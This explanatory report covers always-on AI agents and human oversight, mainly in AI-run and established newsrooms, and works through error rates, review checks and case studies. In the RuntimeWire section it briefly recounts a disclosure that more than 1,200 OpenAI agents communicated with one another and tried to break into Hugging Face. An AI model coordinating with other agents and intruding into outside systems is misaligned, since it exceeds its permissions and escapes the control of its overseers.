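# Continuously running AI agents in journalism, law and finance: reliability, error rates and human oversight

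## What a continuously running agent is and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service so that it can plan and carry out a task in many steps. A continuously running agent works on a schedule or in response to events, without a new human request each time. Some publishers, law firms, traders and banks now use such agents for work in which a mistake can libel someone, damage a client's case or send money to the wrong account. The amount of human checking varies widely among them, and so does what people mean by an error rate.

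Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* (2026) describes the older chatbot arrangement, in which a user asks, the tool answers, and the exchange ends. Kiplinger, the personal finance publisher, similarly distinguishes software that generates content on request from software that takes actions, sometimes on vague instructions. The difference matters for errors because the person who asked a chatbot a question sees the wrong answer and can reject it before anything happens, whereas an agent may send an email at three in the morning that only the recipient reads.

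### One cycle of work

Each cycle begins with a trigger, which can be a scheduled time or an event. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added scheduled tasks to its Cowork product in February 2026, and by July these could run while all the user's devices were offline, according to its *Release notes* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as when new information arrives in a channel the user wants ChatGPT to follow.

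The model then receives the goal and breaks it into steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that does this on its own and can work on one project for hours. At each step the model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. For example, when a supplier's invoice arrives at a company, the agent opens it, looks up the supplier in the accounts, compares the amount with earlier invoices and prepares a payment.

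Memory links one cycle to the next. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026), Microsoft's agent, Autopilot, starts by reading the past 30 days of email, meetings, chats and files that its user can access, and sends and changes nothing at that stage. With stored memory, the user does not have to explain everything again each morning. But memory can also prolong a mistake. If the agent stores the wrong bank details for a supplier on Monday, every later payment to that supplier starts from those details.

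Fixed rules, a verifier agent or a person may check an action before the agent takes it. A fixed rule might limit the size of a payment. A verifier agent is a separate AI system that checks another's output and can block it. Help Net Security reported that Microsoft's design applies data protection policies when the agent is about to send or write something. After the checks, the agent pays the invoice or holds it for approval, records the result and waits for the next trigger.

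### The always-on products of 2026

Several large companies began selling or previewing agents of this kind in 2026. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced "a new category of agents called Autopilots", which it defined as always-on agents that work autonomously, have their own identity and act without a prompt each time, within permissions set by the user and the organisation. The first was called Scout and later renamed Autopilot. Dawn.fi's *Microsoft esitteli uudenlaisen tekoälyagentin* (2026) reported a private preview for late September, and early access for some American customers followed on 17 November. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) describes it as a cloud agent that keeps working after the user switches off their laptop.

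On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, which it describes as "always-on agents" that keep making progress between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Each dot runs on its own cloud computer. When a dot has no task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research through the connected apps. In this mode it can only read, so it cannot send messages or change anything, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*.

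Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October and describes it as an app "where Claude works as a proactive agent". Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?* reported that Duet checks the user's accounts every few hours, so it is "always-on" only in a loose sense. An urgent message that arrives just after one check may wait until the next. Meta's Muse was already out when dots and Duet arrived. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express.

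All of these are general assistants for office work and errands; none was designed specifically for a newsroom, a court registry or a trading desk. OpenAI comes closest to specialised work with a preview of "specialist" dots that have their own credentials. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* reports that the company is testing them internally on invoice processing, procurement and contracting. Duet has a waiting list and Autopilot has a small group of customers, so accounts of how well either behaves still rely heavily on its maker's claims.

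### Three degrees of human involvement

Whether an agent's mistake causes harm depends a good deal on where in its cycle people are involved. There are three usual arrangements, shown here with invented examples.

| Degree | Journalism | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human in the loop**: a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect | An editor reads the agent's story and publishes it | A lawyer reads the agent's claim form and files it | A clerk approves each payment that the agent has prepared |
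| **Human on the loop**: a person monitors the system and can intervene, but does not approve each action | Stories go live while a duty editor watches the site and can pull one | Reminder letters go out while a lawyer watches the log and can stop the series | An agent trades within set limits while a trader watches its positions and can halt it |
| **No human in the loop**: outputs take effect without prior approval, and people deal with errors afterwards | Stories go live overnight and the desk reads the complaints in the morning | Letters go out and the firm hears of a mistake from the recipient | Refunds go out and the accounts team finds the wrong ones at the end of the month |

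One product can fall in all three rows because autonomy is set separately for each action. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that a dot's owner can specify which actions it performs alone, which need approval and which it may never perform. Duet, by contrast, has built-in rules. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, it must get permission before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything, and it may not trade securities or make transfers between accounts even with the user's consent.

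An agent can have a named manager and still act without a human in the loop. Every Autopilot has a responsible manager, and Mynavi News reports that its user can require confirmation before important operations and that IT administrators can cut off its access. The manager may still learn of an action only from the log. Cutting off access works as a kill switch, a control that stops a system at once, but it helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A person on the loop who checks the log once an hour can deal with errors in work finished between checks only after they have happened.

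A clerk who has approved four hundred correct payments may approve the next one without reading it. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own check would have shown it was wrong. It can leave a workplace where human approval is formally required but nobody checks the output.

### Errors per step, per task and per output

An error rate is the share of outputs or tasks that contain an error, and it means little without its denominator. Suppose a newsroom agent starts 100 articles in a month and takes 50 steps on each. It makes errors in 40 of those 5,000 steps, abandons 20 articles and publishes 80, of which 4 contain a false statement. The newsroom can truthfully report an error rate of 0.8% per step, 5% per published article, or 24% per article started if it counts the abandoned ones as failures. Readers of the site care about the 5%, though the manager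 who pays for the agent may care more about the 24%.

Small error rates per step compound quickly over a long task. If each step is correct with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the result, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable would complete it about 90% of the time. To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, an agent would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

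This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose each task has 100 steps. An agent that misreads its instructions in 1 task out of 100, gets every step of that task wrong and does the other 99 tasks perfectly is 99% reliable per step and completes 99% of its tasks. An agent that makes exactly one fatal error in every task is also 99% reliable per step, but it completes none. Without information about how failures cluster, a per-step figure therefore leaves the success rate per task almost undetermined, and only testing whole tasks can establish it.

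Agents can also recover from some errors, for example by repeating a failed search. If a check after each step fixes nine out of ten errors, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and under the same assumptions the share of successful tasks rises from 37% to 90%. This is the strongest argument for verifier agents, but it is weaker when the verifier tends to miss the same errors as the agent it checks, which may well happen if both run on the same model.

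When a developer gives an agent several tries at each test task, the result depends on whether the agent must succeed at least once or every time. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of tries, each independent of the others. Over five tries, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. The first figure (often written pass@5) suits work in which someone can recognise a correct result and discard the rest, as a programmer can by running tests on code. The second is usually more relevant to a continuously running agent in a bank or newsroom, because each run takes effect. An agent that does one daily job correctly 99% of the time has only about an 8% chance of getting through 250 working days without a mistake.

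### Errors that get past the reviewer

Most employers will add a human reviewer. What matters most then is how many errors escape, meaning they pass every check and reach a reader, court, client or market. If an agent produces 100 items a day, 3% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the agent makes 3 errors a day and an average of 0.6 escape, or about 219 over 365 days.

The calculation assumes that the agent works every day of the year and that the reviewer checks every item, corrects the errors she catches, adds none of her own and is as attentive to the hundredth item as to the first. The last assumption is probably the weakest. At 1,000 items a day and the same rates, 2,190 errors a year would go uncaught, but the same reviewer would have a tenth of the time for each item and would be unlikely to still catch 80% of the errors. Many employers would switch to sampling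 review, in which people check only a chosen fraction of the outputs, and no one would catch the errors in the rest.

An editor can also easily miss a rate like this. If errors fall independently and an average of 0.6 escape each day, about 55% of days have no escaped errors, so an editor learns very little from one such day. The chance of a full week without any is between 1 and 2%.

A second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. If a verifier agent catches 80% of the errors and the human reviewer then catches 80% of what remains, the yearly total falls from 219 to about 44. If both miss the same 20% because those errors look plausible, the total stays at 219. Hallucinations, meaning invented content presented as fact, such as a quotation or court case that does not exist, can get past both checks because they can look exactly like the real thing. A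 reviewer will catch them by looking up the source, but not by reading only for sense and style.

Error counts miss some failures because they leave nothing to review. Anthropic concedes that Duet can misjudge urgency, as CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reported, and a reviewer who reads only the morning briefing won't see a message that the agent wrongly left out. Autopilot stops both its automated work and its monitoring when it reaches its spending limit, according to Mynavi News. A stopped agent makes no wrong statements, so its error rate looks excellent even if a filing deadline passes. To count omissions, an employer has to list what should have happened and compare it with what the agent did.

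### What can be undone

The figure of 219 also gives every error the same weight, although some are harder to undo than others. An editor can correct a published article and add a note, though some readers will have seen only the first version. A lawyer may be able to withdraw or amend a court document, but the judge and the other side may already have read it, and a missed deadline can end a claim. A trader can resell a mistaken purchase, but only at the current market price, so any loss remains. A payment often cannot be recalled, and once the money has left the recipient's account, the sender may have to sue to get it back.

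Anthropic's rules for Duet roughly follow this order. Sending, paying, signing and deleting are all hard to undo, and all need approval. The read-only mode of OpenAI's dots goes further, since an agent that can only read leaves nothing to undo. Companies that set their own rules have to sort actions in the same way. Mynavi News advises them to decide in advance which operations need human approval, because checking a project's progress has different consequences from changing its plan or giving information to outsiders.

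Giving more review time to items that are hard to reverse can raise the total number of errors that get through. Suppose 10 of the agent's 100 daily items are payments, the other 90 are internal reports that anyone can correct, and 3% of each are wrong. A reviewer who gives every item equal attention and catches 80% of the errors misses about 22 wrong payments and 197 faulty reports a year. If she shifts time to the payments, and so catches 95% of the wrong payments but only 60% of the faulty reports, she misses only 5 or 6 wrong payments a year, but her total missed errors rise from 219 to about 400. Most companies would accept that trade, but it would look like a failure on a dashboard that showed only the overall error rate.

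## News sites written and published by AI agents

About 30 news operations worldwide now leave much of their editorial work to AI agents, according to Jindex.ai, a database created by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026) looked at five such outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy. Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026) distinguishes such sites from older news aggregators, which collect and republish other people's articles. The newer sites use several AI systems for successive editorial jobs, from picking stories to verifying and writing them.

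The five sites differ most in who checks a story before readers see it. Abu-Fadel (2026) compares their arrangements in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, an article that an AI system drafted and human editors revised.

| Outlet | Last check before publication | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Redazione Zero (Italy) | Verifier agents | No human in the loop |
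| Moj Kraj (Croatia) | Automatic quality score | Apparently no human in the loop |
| RuntimeWire (US) | The founder for some stories, automatic rules for others | Varies by story |
| Tucson Daily Brief (US) | The founder for important stories, nobody for routine digests | Varies by story |
| Journal Métro (Canada) | The editor-in-chief, for every AI draft | Human in the loop |

### Redazione Zero

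Emilio Salmeri, the software developer who publishes Redazione Zero, sets its rules but does not review stories before they go live. Each morning two agents, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model, gather news separately. The system then selects stories and writes them under a public editorial charter. Separate verifier agents look for errors and can block a story. Finally, an AI editor writes a column explaining the day's choices.

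When two agents search separately, one may find a story that the other missed. Separate searches may also expose a false report that only one agent accepted, provided the two models do not make the same mistakes. The column is less useful as a safeguard because a language model can write a sensible reason for a choice even if that reason played no part in it, so readers may not learn how the selection was made.

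The charter bars the agents from covering crime or court cases and from giving medical advice. This rules out some of the stories in which an error would do the most damage, such as one that names the wrong person as a suspect, but it doesn't make the site's other stories more accurate. A report on a company's accounts or a politician's remarks can also libel someone, and only the verifier agents can stop such a report before Redazione Zero publishes it.

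The agents also normally need two independent sources for each story, according to Arab 48. This rule is hard to apply because two websites may have rewritten the same press agency's dispatch. They amount to one source, but an agent that only counts websites will treat them as two. An experienced editor often knows which papers run agency copy. A verifier agent would have to trace each claim to where it first appeared, and many articles don't say where that was.

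Readers who think a story is wrong can object, and the site promises an answer within 48 hours. Salmeri alone decides whether to correct the story, withdraw it or reject the objection. Abu-Fadel quotes him as saying, "The system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct." Salmeri has chosen not to read stories before publication, so he rules only on errors that someone has noticed and reported. Reading the stories first could stop other errors earlier.

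By October 2026 Redazione Zero had published four corrections, one of which involved a misinterpreted fact-check. The system may have misread a published article debunking a rumour, which would be an understandable mistake because such articles repeat the false claim in order to rebut it. It would be more worrying for the design if the system misread a finding from its own verifier, because the error would have been published even though the check worked.

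Four corrections would be 1% of 400 published stories but 0.1% of 4,000, so the count alone does not give an error rate. It also leaves out errors that readers missed or did not report. If readers report one error in ten and Salmeri accepts every valid objection, four corrections suggest about 40 errors. A site with few readers could therefore publish few corrections despite a high error rate.

### What a blocking check can catch

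The term "verifier agent" can refer to many different tasks. AegeanWire (2026), a Turkish site that covers the travel trade with eight AI agents, gives one of the more specific descriptions. Its fact-checking agent extracts every number, date, name and quotation from a draft, compares each with the source text, and removes any claim it can't verify instead of softening it. According to the company's press release, a human editor supervises the pipeline and can pause it at any point, which puts a human on the loop.

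Comparing each article with its source should be good at catching hallucinations. If an agent invents a figure for an airline's new capacity, the figure will be missing from the airline's announcement. But the comparison doesn't catch errors in the source itself. AegeanWire builds its articles from official releases, airline and hotel newsrooms, statistical publications and regulatory filings, so if a hotel group exaggerates its investment plans, an article that copies the exaggeration faithfully will pass.

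Deleting claims can also create errors. Suppose a draft reports an accusation against a tour operator and the operator's denial, but the verifier finds only the accusation in the source text and removes the denial. Every remaining sentence matches the source, yet the article is less fair. A person reading the whole article might well notice the omission, while a check that takes one claim at a time has no obvious way to detect it.

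AegeanWire also publishes its spending on language models and shows its agents at work on an animated newsroom floor. Visitors can see that the fact-checking agent has processed a story, but they would have to compare the story with its source to find out whether the agent did so correctly.

### Moj Kraj: a hundred drafts a day

Tihomir Jauk, a Croatian software engineer, built Moj Kraj ("my area") for small communities that larger news organisations rarely cover. It follows more than 2,000 sources for over 124 localities, including municipal websites, utility companies, traffic notices and weather reports. According to Vzglyad's *Автономные ИИ-редакции вышли на рынок новостей* (2026), an AI system first checks whether each source's terms of use allow the site to use it. The system writes about 100 drafts a day and scores them on qualities such as accuracy, language, tone and neutrality,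 and only 20 to 30 pass.

Vzglyad reports that drafts are published if they pass automatic checks, and it mentions no editor who approves them. If none does, the score is the last thing that could stop an error from reaching readers, although Jauk can presumably change the threshold or switch the system off.

A site that rejects 70 to 80% of its drafts lowers its error rate only if it rejects false drafts more often than sound ones. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts contain a false statement and the site publishes 25. If the score had nothing to do with truth, the site would publish an average of 2.5 false drafts, and the error rate would stay at 10%. If the score caught 8 of the 10 false drafts, the site would publish the other two, an error rate of 8%. Catching 80% of the errors improves the rate so little because the site also rejects 67 of the 90 sound drafts.

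Tone and language are much easier to score than truth, so a review may reject a clumsy but correct notice about a burst water main and pass a fluent one that names the wrong street. Rejecting the correct notice leaves residents uninformed, but the mistake does not appear in any count of published errors. An auditor would need to sample rejected drafts as well as published ones to find it.

Some errors will also come from the sources. If a utility company postpones a planned power cut and forgets to update its website, Moj Kraj will repeat the old date. A local reporter might make the same mistake, but one who phones the company might learn of the change.

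### RuntimeWire's six minutes

RuntimeWire has attracted attention mainly for one scoop. Ryan Merket, a technology entrepreneur in Austin, Texas, founded the site in May 2026 for readers in the technology business. In a talk at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI staff described how more than 1,200 of the company's agents had begun communicating with one another and tried to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. RuntimeWire, which had nobody at the conference, published the story about three hours before the magazine Wired.

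Salkever writes in *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* that Merket saw an OpenAI executive's post about the session on X, got the livestream's transcript before the speakers had finished and gave it to his system. (According to *Ryan Merket*, an interview in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, he supplied a link to the presentation instead.) The system checked the speakers' identities against official documents and compared the talk with records of earlier incidents. Merket reviewed the result and decided to publish it. The first version appeared about six minutes after he had supplied the material.

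The scoop, the best-known achievement of an AI-run newsroom, began with a human request and had a human in the loop. The agents did not find the story on their own. The scoop is good evidence that agents can research and write quickly once someone has spotted the news. Merket says that recognising the story and deciding it was ready still required judgement, and he attributes the speed partly to having prepared the editorial structure beforehand.

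The story was also unusually easy to verify, because the speakers worked for the company they were discussing and made the disclosure in public. Six minutes may be enough to confirm who they were and what they said, but it would rarely be enough to check an anonymous tip that the company denies. Merket told La Nación that he would rather be second with proof than first with a rumour, and he says the site holds stories when the evidence is weak or when it cannot attribute the central facts.

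Merket seems less involved in the rest of the site. In *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, the media journalist Ingram describes many RuntimeWire articles as published automatically or with minimal human oversight, and says that a section called "Investigations" apparently gets more oversight. This makes it hard to generalise from the Black Hat story. For the automatic articles, only the site's rules can stop an error before publication, and Merket would get involved only afterwards.

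Yet Merket's byline appears on every RuntimeWire story. A newspaper byline ordinarily names the person who reported or wrote the piece, but his shows only who is accountable for it. Naming an accountable person has some value, though readers could easily take the byline to mean that he has checked each article himself.

La Nación notes that critics also fault the site's fast coverage for offering less analysis and depth than conventional reporting. An error count would not measure this weakness, because an article can have every name and number right and still not explain why the event matters.

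### Tucson and Montreal

Nicholas De Leon, a veteran technology journalist, reserves human review at Tucson Daily Brief for higher-stakes stories. The site automatically publishes routine digests from RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of a website's latest items. For council meetings, an agent that De Leon calls a "live AI reporter" writes drafts, and he edits and fact-checks every one before publication. He could therefore catch errors in the digests only after they are published.

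De Leon estimates that the council drafts are about 90% ready for publication. This estimate is informative about the effort saved but nearly useless as a measure of reliability, because the missing 10% could be a few clumsy sentences or the result of the vote. Drafts that are nearly right also encourage automation bias.

According to Vzglyad, the site also produces a two-minute podcast in an artificial copy of De Leon's voice and a Spanish-language TikTok channel with a virtual presenter. Errors are harder to correct in these formats. De Leon can change a sentence on the site in a minute, but he would have to produce the audio again, and people who had already listened would probably never hear the new version.

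In Montreal, an entrepreneur revived the bankrupt newspaper Journal Métro with one human hire, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud. AI systems draft the routine news, and Robichaud verifies each draft before publication. Of the five outlets, Journal Métro most clearly keeps a human in the loop for everything the AI writes.

The arrangement is meant to free Robichaud for more complicated local stories, but checking drafts takes time away from that reporting. Suppose the system produces 20 drafts a day and each takes ten minutes to verify properly. He would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on them before reporting anything himself. He could cut that to an hour by giving each draft three minutes, and on most days nobody would notice the difference. Limiting the number of drafts would do more to keep his checks thorough than telling him to be careful.

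### A person who answers for the stories

Salmeri and Merket both accept responsibility for what their systems publish. By contrast, We-News, another Italian site, attributes its articles to "editorial AI agents" with human names. One of them, "Luca Moretti", covers crime and courts, subjects that Redazione Zero avoids.

Fanpage's *Il caso del giornale senza giornalisti, dietro c'è solo un'intelligenza artificiale* examined several We-News pages. An article about a man found dead in Corsico, a town near Milan, appeared to be rewritten from a story in the newspaper Il Giorno. Its AI-generated picture showed a seaside town, but Corsico is far inland. Anyone who knew the area could have caught the error before publication. According to the profile of the site's weather agent, there is editorial supervision, but it is unclear who provides it. Fanpage could find little about the publishing company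 and director of publication named on the site.

In July 2026, La Mia Finanza's *Il caso We-News e il giornalismo senza giornalisti* set out the objections of the Ordine dei Giornalisti, the professional body for Italian journalists. The Ordine complained to the communications regulator and the Ministry of Justice that We-News presents itself as an ordinary news outlet but is not registered as one and has no responsible editor from the professional register. It also asked the authorities to consider seizing the site. The journalists' union filed its own complaint, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *The newspaper without journalists* reported that both bodies wanted the site halted.

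The Ordine accepts AI for research, transcription and drafting, but objects to losing a journalist who verifies sources, selects the news and answers for the result. Redazione Zero only partly meets this objection. Salmeri answers for the result, and readers know where to find him, but he has handed the selection and verification of individual stories to agents. Legal liability is separate from either man's promise. As a practical safeguard, the promise mainly gives the founder a reason to fix the system after an embarrassing mistake, but it doesn't help him discover mistakes that nobody reports.

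### Claims without an audit

All five outlets label their AI-generated work, but readers have much less information about its accuracy. Abu-Fadel points out that the Reuters Institute did not independently audit the sites for its feature, and no such audit of any of the five seems to exist. *Periodismo sin periodistas* (Fieiras Ceide, Fernández Lombao and Túñez López, 2025) analysed the operation and content of early outlets made entirely with AI, but it was published before Merket founded RuntimeWire.

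The reliability claims therefore come only from the founders, though they may be true. Salmeri is fairly candid about the state of his project and told the Reuters Institute that he is still trying to understand how well it can work. But a founder knows mainly about the errors that his checks caught or readers reported, and the errors that matter most for an audit are the ones that both missed. Fanpage's examination of We-News can show that serious faults exist, but it cannot give an error rate for the whole site because it covered only a handful of pages, chosen by journalists who were looking for faults.

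An audit could be fairly small. If assessors checked every factual claim in 300 randomly chosen published stories and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the stories contained errors. They would need to check the claims against the original documents, and phone people where the documents were unclear, because comparing an article with the agent's source text would only repeat the verifier's work. It would also be sensible to check a sample from a conventional local paper the same way, so that the agents are compared with human reporters, who also make errors.

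### Towns without reporters

Jauk argues for Moj Kraj on the grounds that traditional news organisations do not always have the time or money to follow small local sources, whereas an automated system can do so continuously. Without an AI-written notice about roadworks, residents of a small Croatian town may get no notice at all. A modest error rate could therefore be acceptable for this kind of news, though it would be harder to accept for a story accusing the mayor of taking bribes.

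The usual reply is that agents cannot do the reporting such a story would depend on. Jamie Heller, the editor-in-chief of Business Insider, told TheWrap in *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* that AI does "zero" of the work of getting people on the phone, witnessing events or building trust with sources. That describes the five outlets fairly well, though "zero" may be too strong for the future, since agents can already send emails. The outlets' agents can work only from what someone has put on the record. Merket could cover a conference from a distance because someone had streamed it, and De Leon's agent can cover a council meeting because the council meets in public.

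This gives automated local news a bias that fact-checking won't remove. Moj Kraj's sources include many of the institutions that a local reporter would be expected to question. A municipal website may correctly announce that a firm has won a contract but leave out that the firm's owner is the mayor's cousin. An agent can verify the announcement and still miss the family connection, and a second official source would probably not reveal it either.

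The founders mostly accept this. Vzglyad reports that they see AI as a way to automate monotonous work and widen local coverage without replacing reporters who gather information in the field. Whether that happens depends a good deal on money. Journal Métro's model could pay for an editor in a place that would otherwise have none, or it could lead other publishers to decide that one editor is enough. Tucson Daily Brief is not yet profitable, so it is too early to count on these sites to fund much reporting.

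The towns with the strongest case for automated news coverage are also the least able to correct its errors. In a large city, a rival newspaper or an annoyed official will probably spot a false story within hours. A town of 800 people may have no other news outlet and only a few dozen regular readers, and if none of them reports a mistake, the site will have no record of it.

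## AI-written stories and audio at established newspapers

Established newspapers employ reporters and editors who can check AI-written text before readers see it. At Cleveland's Plain Dealer and the news site Business Insider, a person reviews each AI-written story. The Washington Post's personalised podcasts apparently get no human review, since each listener gets a different one. None of the three systems is clearly a full AI agent, because each turns supplied material into text or audio and does not plan a longer task. But the newspapers have standards to enforce and staff who complain when a product breaks them, so outsiders know more about what went wrong.

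### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

Newspapers once had rewrite desks, where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into articles. Chris Quinn, who edits the Plain Dealer and its website Cleveland.com, revived the idea with AI. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that earlier AI tools, which searched websites for leads, had turned up more stories than the newsroom expected, and reporters were spending more time typing than ever. In January 2026 Quinn hired Joshua Newman to have AI do the typing.

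A reporter gathers the facts and quotations and sends notes to Newman, who has an in-house version of ChatGPT turn them into a draft. He reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final check before publication, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*. Two people can therefore stop an error, and one of them usually did the interviews, unlike most reviewers of AI text. A reporter who heard the source speak may notice a false quotation at once, whereas an editor would have to look it up.

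Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that hallucinations occur, most often in quotations, but that none had been published. The desk had been running for about six weeks at that point, and she could know only about errors that someone had noticed.

The checks also take place under some time pressure. Quinn expects the reporters who cover three suburban counties to file four stories a day with the AI's help, though some are only rewritten press releases. In an eight-hour day, that leaves two hours per story for reporting, notes and the final check. Atassi says reporters produce no more stories than before and gain a day a week for work in the field. One staff member told The Spokesman-Review that AI stories go out with minimal guardrails despite claims of thorough editing. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every story. Both accounts could be true if some reviews are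 cursory.

Readers cannot easily judge for themselves, because most stories AI drafts from a reporter's notes carry only the reporter's byline. If the reporter did little more than forward a press release, the byline also names the "Advance Local Express Desk", after the paper's owner. Quinn compares AI to Excel, which newspapers don't credit either, but unlike Excel, AI can invent quotations. An outside researcher trying to measure the desk's error rate could not tell which stories to count.

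*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of failures in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that in September 2026 Cleveland.com put the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter, on a story that appeared during her honeymoon. Durbin said she "did not write or review a word of it". The site said in its correction that someone had added her byline in error, and the story now carries the name of the Express Desk, which uses AI tools. The facts in the story may have been right, and another member of staff may have checked them, but the byline wrongly implied that Durbin had.

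### Business Insider's pilot

Business Insider began more cautiously, with a month-long trial. *Business Insider launching AI pilot for "quick news stories"* (Roush, 2025) reproduces the memo in which editor-in-chief Jamie Heller announced it on 4 December 2025. Staff give a customised version of ChatGPT a piece of news and related articles from the site's archive. ChatGPT writes a story using only that material, an editor revises it, and the site publishes it under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk" with a note explaining how it was made. According to TheWrap, the subjects ranged from obituaries of chief executives to the latest Powerball jackpot.

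Restricting the system to the archive makes it less likely to invent facts, but an obituary based on old articles could say an executive still held a post she had left years earlier.

Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that, after the first week, the site had published fewer than a dozen of these stories and made a minor correction to one. If there were 11 stories, that is an error rate of 9% per published story, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 40%.

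Heller promised to evaluate the pilot by asking how to improve the tool, which teams might use it and whether it frees staff for more distinctive work. She did not mention counting the errors that editors caught, though that count would have been the most useful figure for other newspapers. The pilot was still under way in January 2026. Business Insider does not appear to have published an evaluation since, so it is unclear what the company decided and on what evidence.

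Business Insider's stated policy, quoted in MediaPost's *'Business Insider' To Publish AI-Created Stories Under Business AI Byline*, makes human editors responsible for the accuracy and fairness of everything the site publishes. Its practice may be looser for five niche newsletters that AI compiles from the site's articles. TheWrap reports that an editor can modify each newsletter before it goes out, which doesn't necessarily mean an editor must approve it. The risk is modest because the newsletters are mainly links.

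### A podcast for each listener

The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app in December 2025. It picks Post articles based on the listener's reading history, and listeners can change the mix of topics or swap the computer-generated hosts, according to Michigan Public's *Is The Washington Post's new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?* (2025). The articles have already gone through the paper's normal editing, so any new errors come from the retelling.

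The Post knew before the launch that there would be many errors. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, describes an internal review in which testers marked each script as publishable or not. Over three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed. The testers had instructions to fail any script they were in doubt about, so these figures don't measure the share of scripts containing a false statement. But even if half the failures were precautionary, between 34% and 42% of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish.

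The review concluded that more small changes to the system's instructions were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team recommended a release anyway, with a label warning of possible errors, and said it would work on the remaining problems with the newsroom. The people who could have stopped the errors had seen the test results and chose to go ahead, so this wasn't automation bias.

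Within 48 hours of the launch, Post staff had found mispronounced words, misattributed and invented quotations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told colleagues that the errors were "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wanted the paper to withdraw the tool immediately. These complaints show that serious errors reached listeners, but not how often.

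The Post replied that the podcast was a beta, still in testing, and that this is how companies develop digital products. TheWrap reported that the Post was continuing the project in January 2026, and the Post does not seem to have published any newer test results. Its defence is reasonable for faults that users can see, such as an app crashing, but listeners cannot tell when a quotation is invented, and a general warning does not help them identify it.

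Editors could not review every podcast for a large audience. If 10,000 people each received an eight-minute episode every morning, an editor would need more than 1,300 hours to hear one day's output. Sampling would be feasible, since 100 episodes take about 13 hours. It would give the Post a usable estimate of its error rate but would not catch errors in the other 9,900 episodes. Correcting an invented quotation would also be awkward, because the Post would have to search its stored scripts and find out who had heard it.

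The Post could have editors review its AI-generated audio if it personalised less. The system could produce one spoken segment per article for an editor to approve, and the app could then assemble a different selection for each listener. An editor would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to hear eighty two-minute segments, regardless of the number of subscribers. Listeners would have less choice of hosts and lengths, and the links between segments would still go out unchecked, though they contain little news.

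### Which check was missing

Tobitt's list includes many failures that did not involve a newspaper's own AI system. The table sorts some of them by the check that would most likely have caught the error.

| What happened | Missing check | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of a politician's views as a quotation | Comparing the quotation with a recording or transcript | The reporter or an editor |
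| The Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-written column by an invented author | Confirming who the author was | The commissioning editor |
| Forbes, Vice and others quoted an apparently fake art therapist | Confirming the expert's credentials | The writer of each article |
| Space Daily published an article that opened with an AI system's reply to its instructions | Reading the article | Anyone at the site |

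The politician was Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. A summary may convey someone's position fairly and still be false as a quotation, because readers take words in quotation marks to be the person's own. An editor who asked only whether Poilievre would hold such a view might have approved the quotation.

Nobody at the Mississippi Free Press seems to have suspected the columnist until an invoice arrived under a different name. Wired had caught the supposed freelance journalist Margaux Blanchard in the same way a year earlier. Publishers have therefore probably missed any fake authors who were more careful with their paperwork. In these cases, a person deceived an editor into approving the article, and AI made this easier. Stricter approval would not have helped much unless it included checking the author's identity.

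In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a summer reading list that recommended books that do not exist. An outside supplier had sold the list to several newspapers. Either paper could have looked up the titles, but each may have assumed that the supplier had checked them.

Brown Brothers Media, which owns Space Daily, is the clearest case of publishing without review. The technology site Futurism found that the company had laid off dozens of writers and effectively replaced them with generative AI, publishing a huge number of articles under fake bylines. One Space Daily article from April 2026 began with the AI system's message that it had all the sources it needed and would now write the article. It is unclear whether software published the article automatically or a person published it without reading it.

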